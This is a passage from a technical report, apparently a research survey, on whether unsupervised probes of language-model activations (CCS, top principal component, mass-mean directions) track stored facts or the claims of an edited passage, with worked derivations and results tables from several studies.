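Burns and colleagues ran CCS ten times and kept the run with the lowest loss, and *OpenHalDet* selects among restarts in the same way. In the example, this would almost always pick the direction with the wider separation, which there is the truth direction but could have been the passage direction. Restarts therefore make the result more repeatable but no more likely to be true. Vikrant Varma, one of the researchers behind the 2023 critique, described a case of this in an interview with Filan (2024). Varma thought that when the team added a distracting feature to the prompts, the lower-loss runs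 were the ones that had found it.

If every item conflicts, the best probe combines the truth and passage directions. Each pair then has one half at (+1.5, −1) and the other at (−1.5, +1), where the first number is the position along the truth direction and the second is the position along the passage direction. All the activations lie on a single slanted line, and a unit probe along that line has a loss of 0.020, lower than along either direction alone. This probe responds to the two directions with opposite signs, so the responses can cancel out on agreeing items. If every item agrees, the best probe has the same loss but adds the two responses.

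CCS can select between truth and passage support only if the fitting data include both items where the two agree and items where they conflict. With only one kind of item, its objective rewards blending the two signals.

### What each loss term does in a real model

In the example, the preference for wide separation comes from the confidence loss. Schouten and Bloem tested this by removing one term of the loss at a time. They fitted probes to activations from layer 16 of Llama-2-7B, using 30 random starting points for each dataset. For this test, they used five datasets on which ordinary CCS worked well.

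Schouten and Bloem also checked whether the confidence loss matters only because it rules out the constant output of 0.5. A linear probe can produce that output if its length shrinks to zero or if it points in a direction along which the training activations don't vary. The second case is easy to reach when an activation contains more numbers than there are training examples. The researchers prevented both cases by fixing the probe's length at 1 and removing the directions with no variation. If the confidence loss only prevented the constant output, the consistency loss should then have worked by itself.

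| Dataset | Both terms | Confidence only | Consistency only | Consistency only, both routes blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons | 100% | 100% | 66% | 59% |
| Spanish vocabulary | 99% | 96% | 64% | 74% |
| Cities | 99% | 98% | 70% | 67% |
| Amazon reviews | 93% | 94% | 67% | 64% |
| Film reviews | 87% | 81% | 60% | 58% |

Blocking the routes helped little except on Spanish vocabulary, where accuracy was still 25 points below that of full CCS. The confidence loss contributes most of CCS's accuracy, while the consistency loss mainly reduces variation between runs. Without the consistency loss, the standard deviation between runs rose from below 1 point to 8 on Spanish vocabulary and 9 on film reviews.

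The reason is that a probe of fixed length can only become more confident by turning towards directions along which the activations vary a lot. On film reviews, Schouten and Bloem compared the fitted probes with the activations' principal components, the directions of greatest variance. Probes fitted with consistency alone had almost no component in these directions. Adding the confidence loss moved them closer, and probes fitted with confidence alone had an average cosine similarity above 0.5 with the first component. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.)

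The part of the loss that best explains CCS's accuracy on ordinary data helps when truth is the most prominent difference between the halves of a contrast pair, as it is for simple statements about cities. An edited passage adds a second difference, whether the passage supports the statement, which may be just as prominent. If that difference were larger, the same part of the loss would lead CCS to passage support instead of truth.

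### Solving for the direction directly

Schouten and Bloem argue that the consistency loss rewards the wrong quantity. Along any direction with little variation, the probabilities all stay near 0.5, so each pair sums to nearly one. CCS should instead measure *relative* consistency, which is how little the sum of the two halves of a contrast pair varies compared with how much the halves themselves vary.

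This can be calculated without a random search. Let each row of a matrix *D* be the difference between the two halves of a pair, and let *X* contain all the normalised activations, one per row. Schouten and Bloem solve

(*D*ᵀ*D* − *X*ᵀ*X*) *t*ₖ = *μ*ₖ *t*ₖ.

This is an eigenproblem. Its solutions are directions *t*ₖ at right angles to each other, called eigenvectors, each with a number *μ*ₖ, called its eigenvalue. When an eigenvalue is large, the differences vary much more than the activations along that eigenvector.

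Suppose the two halves of a pair lie at *m* + *v* and *m* − *v* along some direction, where *m* is what they share and *v* is what reverses. The difference contributes (2*v*)² = 4*v*², and the two activations contribute 2*m*² + 2*v*². Subtracting gives 2(*v*² − *m*²), so the eigenvalue is high for features that reverse strongly within pairs and low for features that both halves share.

A second version uses the ratio of the two variances instead of their difference, which equals 2*v*²/(*v*² + *m*²). The two versions can disagree about edited passages. Suppose truth has *v*² = 2.25 and *m*² = 1, while passage support has *v*² = 1 and *m*² = 0.25. The difference version gives 2.5 for truth and 1.5 for passage support, so it ranks truth first. The ratio version gives 1.38 and 1.60, so it ranks passage support first. The ratio version favors the feature with less shared variation relative to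 *v*², even if the other feature is larger. Without any shared variation, as in the earlier example, the ratio is 2 for both features, so this version can't rank them.

#### Spread between runs

Each version gives the same solution on every run, whereas CCS can depend heavily on its starting point. The table compares them using activations taken at the answer word.

| Dataset | CCS, lowest of 30 runs | CCS, median | CCS, highest | Difference version | Ratio version |
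|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Film reviews | 86% | 87% | 88% | 87% | 87% |
| SNLI | 49% | 86% | 90% | 82% | 73% |
| COPA | 51% | 55% | 68% | 53% | 52% |
| RTE | 46% | 50% | 61% | 50% | 50% |

The eigenproblem matches CCS almost exactly where CCS is stable, and gives an accuracy between those of the best and worst CCS runs where it is unstable. Using the eigenproblem removes the dependence on a random start but does not guarantee the right feature.

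SNLI and RTE are the closest of these datasets to the passage problem, because both require the model to judge whether one sentence follows from another in the prompt. Neither contains deliberate conflicts with stored facts, so their unstable results can't show that CCS was switching between the passage and the stored fact. But two CCS runs on SNLI with the same data and method can score 90% and 49%, so a single run is weak evidence when the answer depends on text in the prompt.

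#### What the eigenvalues reveal

If a dataset isolates a single feature, one eigenvalue should be much larger than the others. Schouten and Bloem found this pattern for Amazon reviews. For COPA, two eigenvalues stood out, corresponding to the directions for sentiment and for the correct choice. The eigenvalues for SNLI were spread more evenly still. CCS was less reliable on datasets with more evenly spread eigenvalues, which suggests that much of its instability comes from several features competing within the pairs, though the two-term search may add to it.

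This offers a practical check for edited passages. In the worked example, where half the items conflict, the eigenvalues per pair are 4.5 for truth and 2 for passage support. Both stand out because all the other eigenvalues are zero, and a researcher could then use labelled items to identify each direction.

The check fails if the passage conflicts with the stored fact on every item. Truth and passage support then always change together, so the eigenproblem has one eigenvalue of 6.5, for the direction that blends them, and the rest are zero. The result looks like one from a dataset with a single feature, even though this dataset contains two. A large first eigenvalue is reassuring only if the fitting data include items that keep the candidate features from always changing together.

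### The theorem that any feature can reach the best loss

Farquhar and colleagues proved that any way of answering the questions can achieve the best possible CCS loss, so the problem extends well beyond passage support.

Let *h* be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question. Define a probe that outputs *h* for the first half of the pair and 1 − *h* for the second. The consistency loss is then

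[*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*))]² = 0,

and the confidence loss is min{*h*, 1 − *h*}², which is also zero because one of the two numbers is always 0. The probe has the lowest possible loss, and its answer to each question is *h*. The rule could be "1 if the first answer is true", "1 if the passage supports the first answer", or the result of a coin toss for each question.

In Filan's deliberately absurd example, a probe could respond to "Are cats mammals?" with the answer to whether Tony Abbott is prime minister of Australia. Its loss stays low as long as it gives opposite, confident outputs for "yes" and "no".

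A real probe never outputs exactly 0 or 1, so Farquhar and colleagues also proved a version for probes that are less than certain. Start with any probe and choose the questions on which to change its answer. For each of these, replace *p*⁺ with 1 − *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ with 1 − *p*⁻. The consistency loss becomes

[(1 − *p*⁺) + (1 − *p*⁻) − 1]² = [1 − *p*⁺ − *p*⁻]²,

which equals the original loss. The symmetric confidence loss doesn't change either, because it takes the minimum over the same four numbers. For instance, outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, and the total symmetric loss is 0.02 both before and after. The original confidence loss would fall from 0.04 to 0.01, which is why the theorem needs the corrected version.

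In a mixed set of passages, reversing the outputs of a probe that always follows the stored fact, but only on the conflicting items, produces a probe that always follows the passage and has exactly the same loss. Reversing only some of the conflicting items also leaves the loss unchanged. CCS does not penalize a probe for following the passage on 80% of the conflicting items and the stored fact on the other 20%, because it measures consistency only within pairs, not between questions.

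### Whether a linear probe can express the rival feature

One objection is that CCS searches only over linear probes, which can't reproduce most arbitrary rules. For example, a single direction in a model's activations is unlikely to encode the prime minister of Australia when the question is about cats. If truth were the only simple feature that reversed within pairs, CCS could find it despite the theorem.

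Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems show only that the rival probes exist, not that a linear probe can express them or that training will find them. They reply that the case for CCS then rests on what is easy to find, which depends on the prompt, the optimiser and the model. They see no robust argument that any of these favours knowledge. In the interview with Filan, Varma likewise says that everything depends on "what is simple to extract". Farquhar and colleagues also fitted linear probes to prompts with an added word or opinion, and the probes often tracked the addition.

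The objection is also weaker than it first appears for the pairs used in fitting. Burns and colleagues used 600 training questions from most datasets. With one prompt per question, that gives 600 pairs, or 1,200 activations, whereas each activation in LLaMA-2-13B has 5,120 dimensions. With so many more dimensions than examples, a linear probe can usually fit almost any labelling of the training pairs, including a random one. A probe fitted to random labels would fail on new questions, so low loss on the training pairs is weak evidence that a probe generalizes, and researchers should also check the loss on held-out pairs. A probe that tracks whether the passage supports an answer would pass that check too, because passage support applies to new questions in the same way.

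#### Features that depend on two things at once

A more technical form of the objection concerns features that both halves of a pair share. Farquhar and colleagues added either "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each prompt. Both halves of a pair received the same word, so a direction for the word alone would give them equal probabilities and fail the consistency test. To pass, the probe needs a direction for whether the prompt contains "Banana", reversed if the prompt also contains the second answer. A linear probe can't compute this exclusive or (XOR) from separate directions for the word and the answer, so the model must already represent it.

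Sam Marks doubted that models would represent XORs of unrelated features, and tested this in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (2024). Marks put "Alice:" or "Bob:" before statements about cities and their negations, then fitted labelled linear probes to LLaMA-2-13B. The probes could detect whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present, although the model had no evident use for that fact. They still could after Marks separately subtracted the mean activation of the negated statements and that of the unnegated ones. The normalisation step in CCS does the same, removing the direction for the answer word but leaving its combinations with other features. Probes for such combinations were perfect or nearly perfect in every case Marks tried. A commenter who tested a different pair of features in another model reached only 75%, so the pattern may not be universal.

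In the yes/no format, a prompt is true if it ends with "Yes" after a correct candidate or "No" after a wrong one. Passage support combines the candidate and the answer word in the same way, with "supported" in place of "correct". If a linear probe can detect one combination, there is no general reason it couldn't detect the other. In the completion format, the probe doesn't need to combine anything with the answer word, because the half of the pair that ends with "Taiwan" is the one that agrees with the passage.

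#### Why passage support is an easy case

The objection is strong for coin tosses and prime ministers but weak for passage support. A model needs to represent what a text supports to predict how it will continue, and the behavioural studies show that models often output the passage answer. That output doesn't prove that passage support lies along a single direction at the probed token, but the SNLI results come closer to proving it. On questions whose answers depend on a sentence in the prompt, the best CCS run reached 90% at the answer word and 93% at the full stop. A linear probe can therefore express a relation very close to "the passage supports this answer".

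A similar distinction came up in the comments on Marks's post. Rohin Shah, a co-author of the 2023 critique, argued that "true according to Alice" is a far more natural feature than a combination involving "Banana", since a model can use it to predict what Alice will write. Marks agreed, and thought a limited number of such natural features might be manageable but arbitrary combinations would not be. "True according to the passage" is also a natural feature in this sense.

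Farquhar and colleagues are less optimistic that the number of such features is small. They expect language models to represent the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and individuals, all of which could satisfy the same consistency rules. Whether there are two such features or thousands matters for any plan to list the candidates and pick out the model's own knowledge, but for an edited passage, two are enough to make it uncertain which answer the search will follow.

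Adding more logical rules would exclude some competing features. Filan suggests requiring that any probe that labels a statement true also label its implications true. This should remove accidental features such as the "Banana" combination. It would help less with a coherent false passage, because the claims in such a passage also imply one another. After entity substitution, however, rules that connect the answer to the unedited details could favour the stored fact. Varma is pessimistic about the general strategy, since a capable model may represent another agent's beliefs as consistently as its own. Varma thinks it would be more promising to look for a difference in how the model computes the two. For example, the model might compute what is true in earlier layers, before it computes what someone else would say. Varma knew of no such established difference that a probe could use.

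## What principal components and mean differences pick out

CCS finds its direction through a search that can return different directions. The top principal component and the mass-mean direction are calculated directly from the same contrast pairs, so it is possible to work out on paper which answer each should favour. For the top component, this depends on whether the activations vary more with truth or with passage support. For mass-mean, it also depends on the labels and on how much of the fitting data has a passage that conflicts with the stored fact.

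### The direction of greatest variance

Burns and colleagues call their principal-component method CRC-TPC, short for contrastive representation clustering by the top principal component. It takes one difference per pair from the normalised activations,

*d*ᵢ = *x̃*ᵢ⁺ − *x̃*ᵢ⁻,

and finds the direction *v* of length 1 for which the average of (*v* · *d*ᵢ)² is largest. Normalisation has already set the average difference to zero, so this quantity is the variance along *v*. The method then sorts the pairs by whether *v* · *d*ᵢ is positive or negative. As with CCS, the researcher has to fix the sign using agreeing items.

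The two halves of a pair are nearly the same text, except that one is true and the other false, so whatever differs most between them should relate to truth. On ordinary data, the method works almost as well as CCS. Across five models and ten datasets, Burns and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 70.1% for the top component and 71.2% for CCS. When they put wrongly answered questions before each prompt, the top component's average barely changed (70.0%). On UnifiedQA, however, it fell from 78.8% to 76.7%, while CCS improved slightly.

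The two methods have more in common than their descriptions suggest. Let *X* and *Y* be the positions of the two halves along some direction. After normalisation both average zero, so

Var(*X* − *Y*) = E(*X*²) + E(*Y*²) − 2E(*XY*).

Laurito and colleagues point out that the first two terms are large when the halves lie far from zero, which the confidence loss in CCS also rewards. The last term is large when they lie on opposite sides of zero, which the consistency loss rewards. Farquhar and colleagues found that, in every case they tried, the two methods' predictions agreed more often than those of independent methods with the same accuracy would. If one method finds a direction that tracks whether the passage supports a statement, the other probably will too.

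High variance doesn't show that a model relies on a feature, though. Burns and colleagues note that stretching a direction in activation space wouldn't change the network's behaviour if later layers shrank it again. They also tried a variant that looks for a direction along which the differences form two groups, with little spread within each group relative to the total spread. Stretching doesn't affect the ratio of these spreads. The variant's average accuracy was 70.2%.

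### The difference between two means

The mass-mean direction is simpler still:

*θ* = *μ*(true) − *μ*(false),

where each *μ* is the average activation of the statements with that label. With contrast pairs, this is the average of the true half minus the false half.

Mass-mean is a supervised method. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) describes it that way and computes it from gold labels. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) uses it alongside support vector machines and logistic regression, which also learn from labels. So when the passage conflicts with the stored fact, whoever labels the item has already chosen which one counts as true.

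The method becomes informative when the labels come from agreeing items, because those labels don't depend on which source the annotator checks.

The same subtraction can also produce directions unrelated to truth. *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026) takes the difference between the mean activations of prompts with and without a knowledge conflict. Adding a multiple of this direction to the final token's activation in a conflicting prompt shifts the model between its stored answer and the one in the context. But the paper groups prompts by whether these two sources disagree, rather than by whether an answer is true.

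### A simplified model with two features

A small model shows how the two methods treat a mixture of agreeing and conflicting items. It is an illustration, and its numbers are not measurements. Suppose that after normalisation each pair difference is

*d* = *s*(*αw* + *tβc*).

Here *w* is a direction for truth in the world and *c* is a direction for passage support, both of length 1 and at right angles. *α* and *β* measure how strongly the activations encode each feature. The label *s* is +1 if the first half is true in the world and −1 if the second half is, and *t* is +1 on agreeing items and −1 on conflicting ones.

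For the edited passage about the First World War, with Germany in the first half and Taiwan in the second, *s* is 1 and *t* is −1, so the difference is *αw* − *βc*. With the original passage, it would be *αw* + *βc*. We also assume that the true answer comes first in half of the agreeing items and half of the conflicting ones, so that normalisation preserves both features.

The top component depends on the average of *dd*ᵀ, known as the second-moment matrix. Multiplying out removes *s*, because *s*² is always 1. If a fraction *q* of the items conflict, the average of *t* is (1 − *q*) − *q* = 1 − 2*q*. The matrix is therefore

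*M* = *α*²*ww*ᵀ + *β*²*cc*ᵀ + (1 − 2*q*)*αβ*(*wc*ᵀ + *cw*ᵀ).

The first two terms give the variance along each feature, and the third describes how the features vary together. The top component points along *αw* + *βc* when no items conflict and along *αw* − *βc* when all of them do. When half the items conflict, the third term is zero and the top component is the stronger feature.

#### The top component follows the stronger feature

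The direction changes with *q*, but the answer it favours does not. Let *v*₁ and *v*₂ be the parts of the top component along *w* and *c*. Take items with the stored answer in the first half, so that a positive score favours that answer. The scores are

agreeing item: *αv*₁ + *βv*₂
conflicting item: *αv*₁ − *βv*₂.

Their product is *α*²*v*₁² − *β*²*v*₂². Once the researcher has fixed the sign so that the agreeing score is positive, the conflicting score has the same sign as this product. If truth is the stronger feature, the top component is at least as closely aligned with *w* as with *c*, so *v*₁² is at least as large as *v*₂² and the product is positive. The component then ranks the stored answer higher. If passage support is stronger, the product is negative by the same argument, and the component ranks the passage answer higher. The argument does not depend on *q*.

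The sign gets harder to determine as more of the items used for fitting conflict. With *α* = 2 and *β* = 3, the score on agreeing items falls from 3.6 when none of the items used for fitting conflict to 1.4 when all of them do.

#### Correct labels can produce a direction that follows the passage

Now suppose that the researcher uses mass-mean and labels every item by the facts. Each pair contributes its true half minus its false half, which is *αw* + *tβc*. The average is

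*θ* = *αw* + (1 − 2*q*)*βc*.

On a conflicting item, the score of the stored answer over the passage answer is

(*αw* − *βc*) · *θ* = *α*² − (1 − 2*q*)*β*².

With *α* = 2 and *β* = 3, this equals 18*q* − 5, which is negative when *q* is below 5/18, or about 28%. Below that share, the direction follows the passage even though every label is factually correct, because passage support coincides with truth in most of the items used for fitting and has the stronger signal.

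In general, the switch occurs at *q* = ½(1 − *α*²/*β*²). If truth is at least as strong as passage support, a direction fitted with factual labels always ranks the stored answer higher on conflicting items. The stronger passage support is relative to truth, the closer the switch is to 50%.

The score on agreeing items is *α*² + (1 − 2*q*)*β*², or 13 − 18*q* in the example, which gives a second threshold: the score turns negative when *q* exceeds about 72%. Above that, the direction mostly measures opposition to the passage, so it ranks the stored answer higher on conflicting items but gets agreeing items wrong. A researcher who then fixed the sign on agreeing items, as is usual, would reverse the direction and make it follow the passage again.

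When labels follow the passage, the average is (1 − 2*q*)*αw* + *βc*. The passage answer then outscores the stored one on conflicting items by *β*² − (1 − 2*q*)*α*². In the example this margin is 5 + 8*q*, which is positive at every conflict share. If the two strengths were swapped, passage labels would produce a direction that followed the stored fact until conflicts made up 28% of the data.

The table gives the scores on conflicting items for *α* = 2 and *β* = 3. A positive score means the stored answer ranks higher. Only the signs are comparable between columns, because the mass-mean directions don't have length 1.

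| Conflict share | Top component, sign fixed on agreeing items | Mass-mean, factual labels | Mass-mean, passage labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1.4 | −5 | −5 |
| 25% | −1.9 | −0.5 | −7 |
| 50% | −3.0 | +4 | −9 |
| 75% | −3.6 | +8.5 | −11 |
| 100% | −3.6 | +13 | −13 |

When there are no conflicts, all three columns describe the same direction, so any difference between the methods in that case must come from something the model leaves out. At 50%, the top component and the factual mass-mean direction rank opposite answers higher on the same activations. This disagreement comes only from the labels, so it is not evidence that mass-mean is better at finding the language model's stored fact.

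### What mass-mean probes were designed to fix

Marks and Tegmark introduced mass-mean probes to deal with a weakness of logistic regression, the usual way to fit a labelled probe. Suppose the direction for truth is not at right angles to the direction for an unrelated feature. Logistic regression then tilts the probe away from the unrelated feature to separate the training statements more cleanly, so the probe no longer points along the truth direction. Subtracting the mean for false statements from the mean for true ones avoids this, because the unrelated feature varies equally in both groups and averages out.

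That argument holds only if the other feature varies independently of truth. Passage support is independent of truth only when half the items conflict, which is why the *c* term in *θ* vanishes at exactly that share. On agreeing items, passage support matches truth perfectly, so averaging over more of them doesn't remove its effect.

Marks and Tegmark also looked for directions that affect a model's output. They fitted directions on city statements and added them to the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model's activations for false vocabulary statements. The mass-mean direction produced 77% of the full effect and the logistic regression direction 13%. When the training data also included negated city statements, the figures were 85% for mass-mean, 33% for logistic regression and 31% for CCS.

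These results are strong evidence that mass-mean directions work for intervention, but they don't establish that the directions isolate truth. Marks and Tegmark fitted another mass-mean direction on text that was merely likely or unlikely, with no factual content. It produced 70% of the full effect, even though such probes classified true and false statements poorly. A mass-mean direction fitted on agreeing passages could therefore change the model's answers considerably and still track whether the passage supports a statement.

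#### Features that reverse in real data

Something like the two-feature model occurs in real activations. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) found in *Truth is Universal* that true and false statements separate within a two-dimensional space. One direction in this space points from false to true for all statements. The other does so for affirmative statements but points from true to false for negated ones, so negation corresponds to the conflicting passage in the two-feature model.

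In the 13-billion-parameter model, Marks and Tegmark's mass-mean direction from "larger than" sentences mislabelled most "smaller than" sentences, like a direction fitted at a conflict share of zero with the reversing feature stronger. Probes fitted on both kinds of sentence transferred better to other datasets, as the two-feature model would predict. However, fitting on both kinds reduced the mass-mean direction's intervention effect in the 13-billion-parameter model from 71% to 26%, which Marks and Tegmark could not explain. Mixing in reversed examples therefore helps classification but may have other effects that the two-feature model can't explain.

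### Where real activations depart from the model

In the model, a direction follows the same answer on every conflicting item, and the switch at 28% is abrupt. Real activations are noisy. If each pair difference also varies at random with a standard deviation of 2 in every direction, the factual mass-mean direction follows the passage on 76% of conflicting items when no fitting items conflict, 54% when 25% do, and 16% when 50% do. Over the same range, its accuracy on agreeing items falls from 96% to 84%, because it loses the contribution from passage support. A researcher who chose the direction with the highest accuracy on agreeing items would therefore choose the one that follows the passage most often.

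Marks and Tegmark propose a correction for when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. They multiply the mass-mean direction by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix, which gives less weight to features that vary a lot among statements with the same label. With the noise just described, this would lower the threshold from 28% to about 10%. The correction makes no difference when there are no conflicts, because passage support then never varies within a class.

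The two features may also overlap. If the cosine similarity between *w* and *c* is 0.5, the switch for the uncorrected direction moves from 28% to 42%. The strengths may also differ from item to item. For example, an edited passage that still contains details about Germany may support Taiwan less strongly than the original supported Germany.

The layer matters too. In the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model, Marks and Tegmark found that the direction separating true from false city statements was opposite to the direction for their negations in early layers, at right angles to it in later ones, and aligned with it later still. If passage support and truth behave similarly, the top component could follow the passage at one layer and the stored fact at another.

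A further assumption is that the two correct labels are about equally common in the dataset. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* tested this by removing questions with one of the two labels from existing datasets. CCS's accuracy fell considerably once the split reached 20/80 for film reviews and 10/90 for the inference dataset RTE. The post argues that the same problem affects principal components, because both methods start from the same normalised pairs, but its published results are for CCS.

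#### Other features and the choice of token

The top component is more vulnerable than mass-mean to features unrelated to either answer. In the example, the largest variance is 9 at a conflict share of 50%, so an unrelated feature with a variance of 10 would become the top component. Mass-mean would average that feature out, given enough items. Laurito and colleagues produced a clear case with Mistral-7B by adding one of two random words to the end of each film-review prompt. The top component's accuracy was 51%, but it rose to 81% when they first grouped similar pairs and normalised each group separately.

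Schouten and Bloem's 2025 tables show a similar failure on city statements and others, without added words. All figures are for layer 16 of Llama-2-7B. The last column gives the most accurate of the first five principal components at the full stop.

| Dataset | CCS median, answer word | Top component, answer word | CCS median, full stop | Top component, full stop | Best of five, full stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
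| Number comparisons | 100% | 100% | 92% | 56% | 94% (fourth) |
| Spanish vocabulary | 99% | 98% | 99% | 99% | 99% (first) |
| Cities | 99% | 99% | 98% | 51% | 97% (second) |
| Amazon reviews | 94% | 94% | 93% | 53% | 92% (second) |
| Film reviews | 87% | 87% | 88% | 87% | 87% (first) |
| EntailmentBank | 86% | 82% | 93% | 86% | 86% (first) |
| SNLI | 86% | 77% | 85% | 81% | 81% (first) |
| COPA | 55% | 54% | 47% | 49% | 65% (fifth) |
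| RTE | 50% | 49% | 57% | 58% | 66% (second) |

At the answer word, the top principal component and CCS were nearly equal on the simple datasets. At the full stop, the top component dropped to near chance on three of them, while CCS stayed above 90%. A lower-ranked component recovered the information each time, so it was still present. On EntailmentBank and SNLI, where the right answer depends on sentences in the prompt, the top component was four to nine points behind the median CCS run at both positions. This gap is a reason not to treat the two methods as interchangeable on edited passages.

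Schouten and Bloem suggest that the top component fails at the full stop because it finds a direction with high overall variance. For example, if the two halves vary independently along some direction with a variance of 5 each, the variance formula gives their difference a variance of 10, even though nothing reverses between them. That direction would rank above a genuine contrast with a variance of 9. The eigenproblem that Schouten and Bloem propose would give the independently varying direction a score of zero.

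Taking activations at the answer word isn't always safer. When Marks and Tegmark ran principal component analysis on single statements, they used activations at the final punctuation mark, because at the last word the top components sometimes captured the word itself, for example by grouping all statements that end in "China". The same could happen with pairs that end in "Germany" and "Taiwan".

It therefore makes sense to inspect several components, but we can't always tell which one to use from agreeing items. In the two-feature model at a conflict share of 50%, the first component is passage support and the second is truth. Both are perfectly accurate on agreeing items, but they rank opposite answers higher on every conflicting item.

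## Experiments that fit directions on prompts containing a rival answer

In the two-feature model, the top principal component follows whichever feature the activations encode more strongly. Determining how strongly a real model encodes a rival answer requires experiments. Several research groups have fitted directions on prompts that contain a competing feature, such as wrong answers to other questions, random words, the opinions of invented characters or the political slant of a statement.

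### Wrong answers before every question

Burns and colleagues put the same prefix before each prompt: seven questions with absurd answers, such as that Abraham Lincoln was president in 1955 and that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. They hoped models would imitate these answers and get the next question wrong, even if the activations still encoded the right answer. The table gives average accuracy over ten datasets, without and with the prefix. "Output" compares the probabilities of the two answer labels, using a threshold that makes the model pick each label half the time.

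| Model | Output | CCS | Top component |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% → 65.6% | 62.1% → 62.2% | 65.7% → 65.6% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% → 75.5% | 78.5% → 75.4% | 77.0% → 77.4% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% → 59.2% | 61.7% → 61.2% | 60.8% → 61.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% → 56.0% | 71.5% → 73.2% | 68.3% → 69.4% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% → 70.9% | 82.1% → 83.8% | 78.8% → 76.7% |
| T0 | 90.5% → 88.2% | 77.6% → 75.0% | 65.3% → 64.6% |

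UnifiedQA was the only model whose output accuracy fell by more than three points, so it provides the only real test of whether a direction stays accurate when the output becomes less accurate. CCS stayed accurate on the encoder's activations but not on the decoder's.

This is weak evidence about edited passages, because the prefix was the same for every item and offered no answer to the question that followed, whereas an edited passage supports a particular wrong answer to a particular question. Both halves of each contrast pair contained the prefix, and normalisation subtracts any constant shift it causes. The prefix also seems to have shifted UnifiedQA's output away from the task. For film reviews, the model's two most probable next words were normally "positive" and "negative", but after the prefix many of the most probable words were numbers. Burns and colleagues read this as some evidence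 of imitation, since several answers in the prefix are numbers, but a number is not a rival answer to whether a review is positive.

### A random word at the end of the prompt

Farquhar and colleagues varied the added text from item to item. They fitted CCS, the top principal component and k-means, which sorts the differences between paired activations into two groups, on each of three models. The models were Chinchilla (70 billion parameters), T5-11B and T5-FLAN-XXL (a version of T5-11B further trained on instructions). They ran every method from 50 random seeds and reported all the runs. They used logistic regression with labels as a ceiling.

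In the first experiment, a random half of the prompts ended with "Banana" and the other half with "Shed". On film reviews with Chinchilla, all three unsupervised methods fell to 50% accuracy at predicting sentiment. The top component and k-means instead predicted the added word with high accuracy. CCS runs split into groups, and many predicted the word perfectly. The activations still contained the sentiment, since logistic regression trained on labels could recover it from them.

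The result varied with the dataset and the model. When the task was to pick a text's topic, Chinchilla's top component separated the right choices from the wrong ones, and the second component tracked the added word. The top component and k-means then did well on the task, while CCS found the topic on some runs and the word on others. The added words affected T5-FLAN-XXL less, although its CCS runs also split. These splits fit Schouten and Bloem's finding that CCS is unstable on datasets whose pairs differ in more than one prominent way.

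### A character's stated opinion

In their second experiment, Farquhar and colleagues used the opinion of a character called Alice as the rival, which supports one of the answers, unlike a random word. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, gave the review, and included her opinion that it was positive or negative. It ended with the question "What do you think?" and one of the two labels. The researchers chose Alice's opinion at random, so it was wrong about half the time.

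On Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately and did badly on the sentiment of the review. CCS runs no longer split into groups. The two accuracies can be turned into a rate like the passage-following rate. Let *f* be the accuracy for the correct labels and *a* the accuracy for Alice's. If Alice is right on half the items, the share of disagreements on which the direction sides with Alice is

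*P* = *a* − *f* + ½.

A direction with 95% accuracy for Alice and 50% for the truth would therefore side with Alice on 95% of the disagreements.

One mention of the opinion was enough to produce this result in Chinchilla and T5-11B. T5-FLAN-XXL needed several, so the main comparison used five for that model. Repetition matters for edited passages too, because entity substitution replaces every mention of the true answer, so a long passage may name the substitute many times. In Chinchilla, directions at every layer the researchers tried were prone to predict Alice's opinion.

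The experiment also covered BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about a passage. Each prompt contained an accurate passage, a question and then Alice's view of the answer. The methods again mostly found Alice's view, although it was a bare assertion and the passage supported the correct answer. The exception was CCS on T5-FLAN-XXL, where runs were split. An unsupervised direction therefore does not always follow the passage when the prompt also contains another answer.

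Farquhar and colleagues point out that these results have another explanation, which is that the direction may detect only whether the last word of the prompt matches the word in Alice's opinion, without representing that Alice believes anything. Edited passages have the same weakness in the completion format, where "Taiwan" matches a word in the passage and "Germany" does not. Adding a third candidate that the passage mentions but doesn't support would help to distinguish word matching from tracking what the passage claims.

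The effect is weaker in some other models. Laurito and colleagues repeated the experiment on Mistral-7B and found that only a few CCS runs followed Alice, and most fell to about chance on the sentiment. The top component was 68% accurate on the sentiment, so it sided with Alice on at most 64% of the prompts where she was wrong, even if it made no errors when she was right. In their other models, Alice's opinion often misled the probes, but less than in the original study. It hardly affected some of the outputs. Phi-3's output, for example, was 93% accurate on the original prompts and 92% with the opinion added.

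### An opinion the model has to infer

Farquhar and colleagues' third experiment is more like an edited passage, because the rival answer systematically opposes the truth. The task was to choose which of two topics fit a text. Before the question, the prompt showed Alice answering three examples and explained that she dislikes capitalism and always answers wrongly when the topic is "company". The final question did not include Alice's answer, so the model had to infer it.

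Half the texts were about companies. Alice's answer was always wrong on those and right on the rest, so the design is equivalent to a conflict share of 50%. The sign of each direction was set using only the other topics, which is the same precaution as fixing it on agreeing items.

With Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS runs followed Alice's opinion on the company texts, and the others mostly gave the right topic. All the runs did fairly well on the other topics. They differed only in their starting weights, as in the worked example where CCS has one minimum at the truth direction and another at the passage direction. The top component and k-means stayed highly accurate on company texts, but a plot of the first three components showed separate clusters for the right choice and for Alice's, so Farquhar and colleagues think these methods could also have picked up Alice's opinion.

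The two T5 models didn't show this split. On T5-11B, CCS mostly learned to tell companies from everything else, with or without the change to Alice's answers. On T5-FLAN-XXL, accuracy was high in all conditions.

Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the split on three smaller models. On Mistral-7B, no CCS run came close to zero accuracy on company texts, and the top component was 100% accurate both on these and on the other topics. The models' outputs, however, changed a great deal:

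| Model | Company texts, Alice always right | Company texts, Alice avoids "company" | Other texts, Alice always right | Other texts, Alice avoids "company" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 96% | 39% | 98% | 62% |
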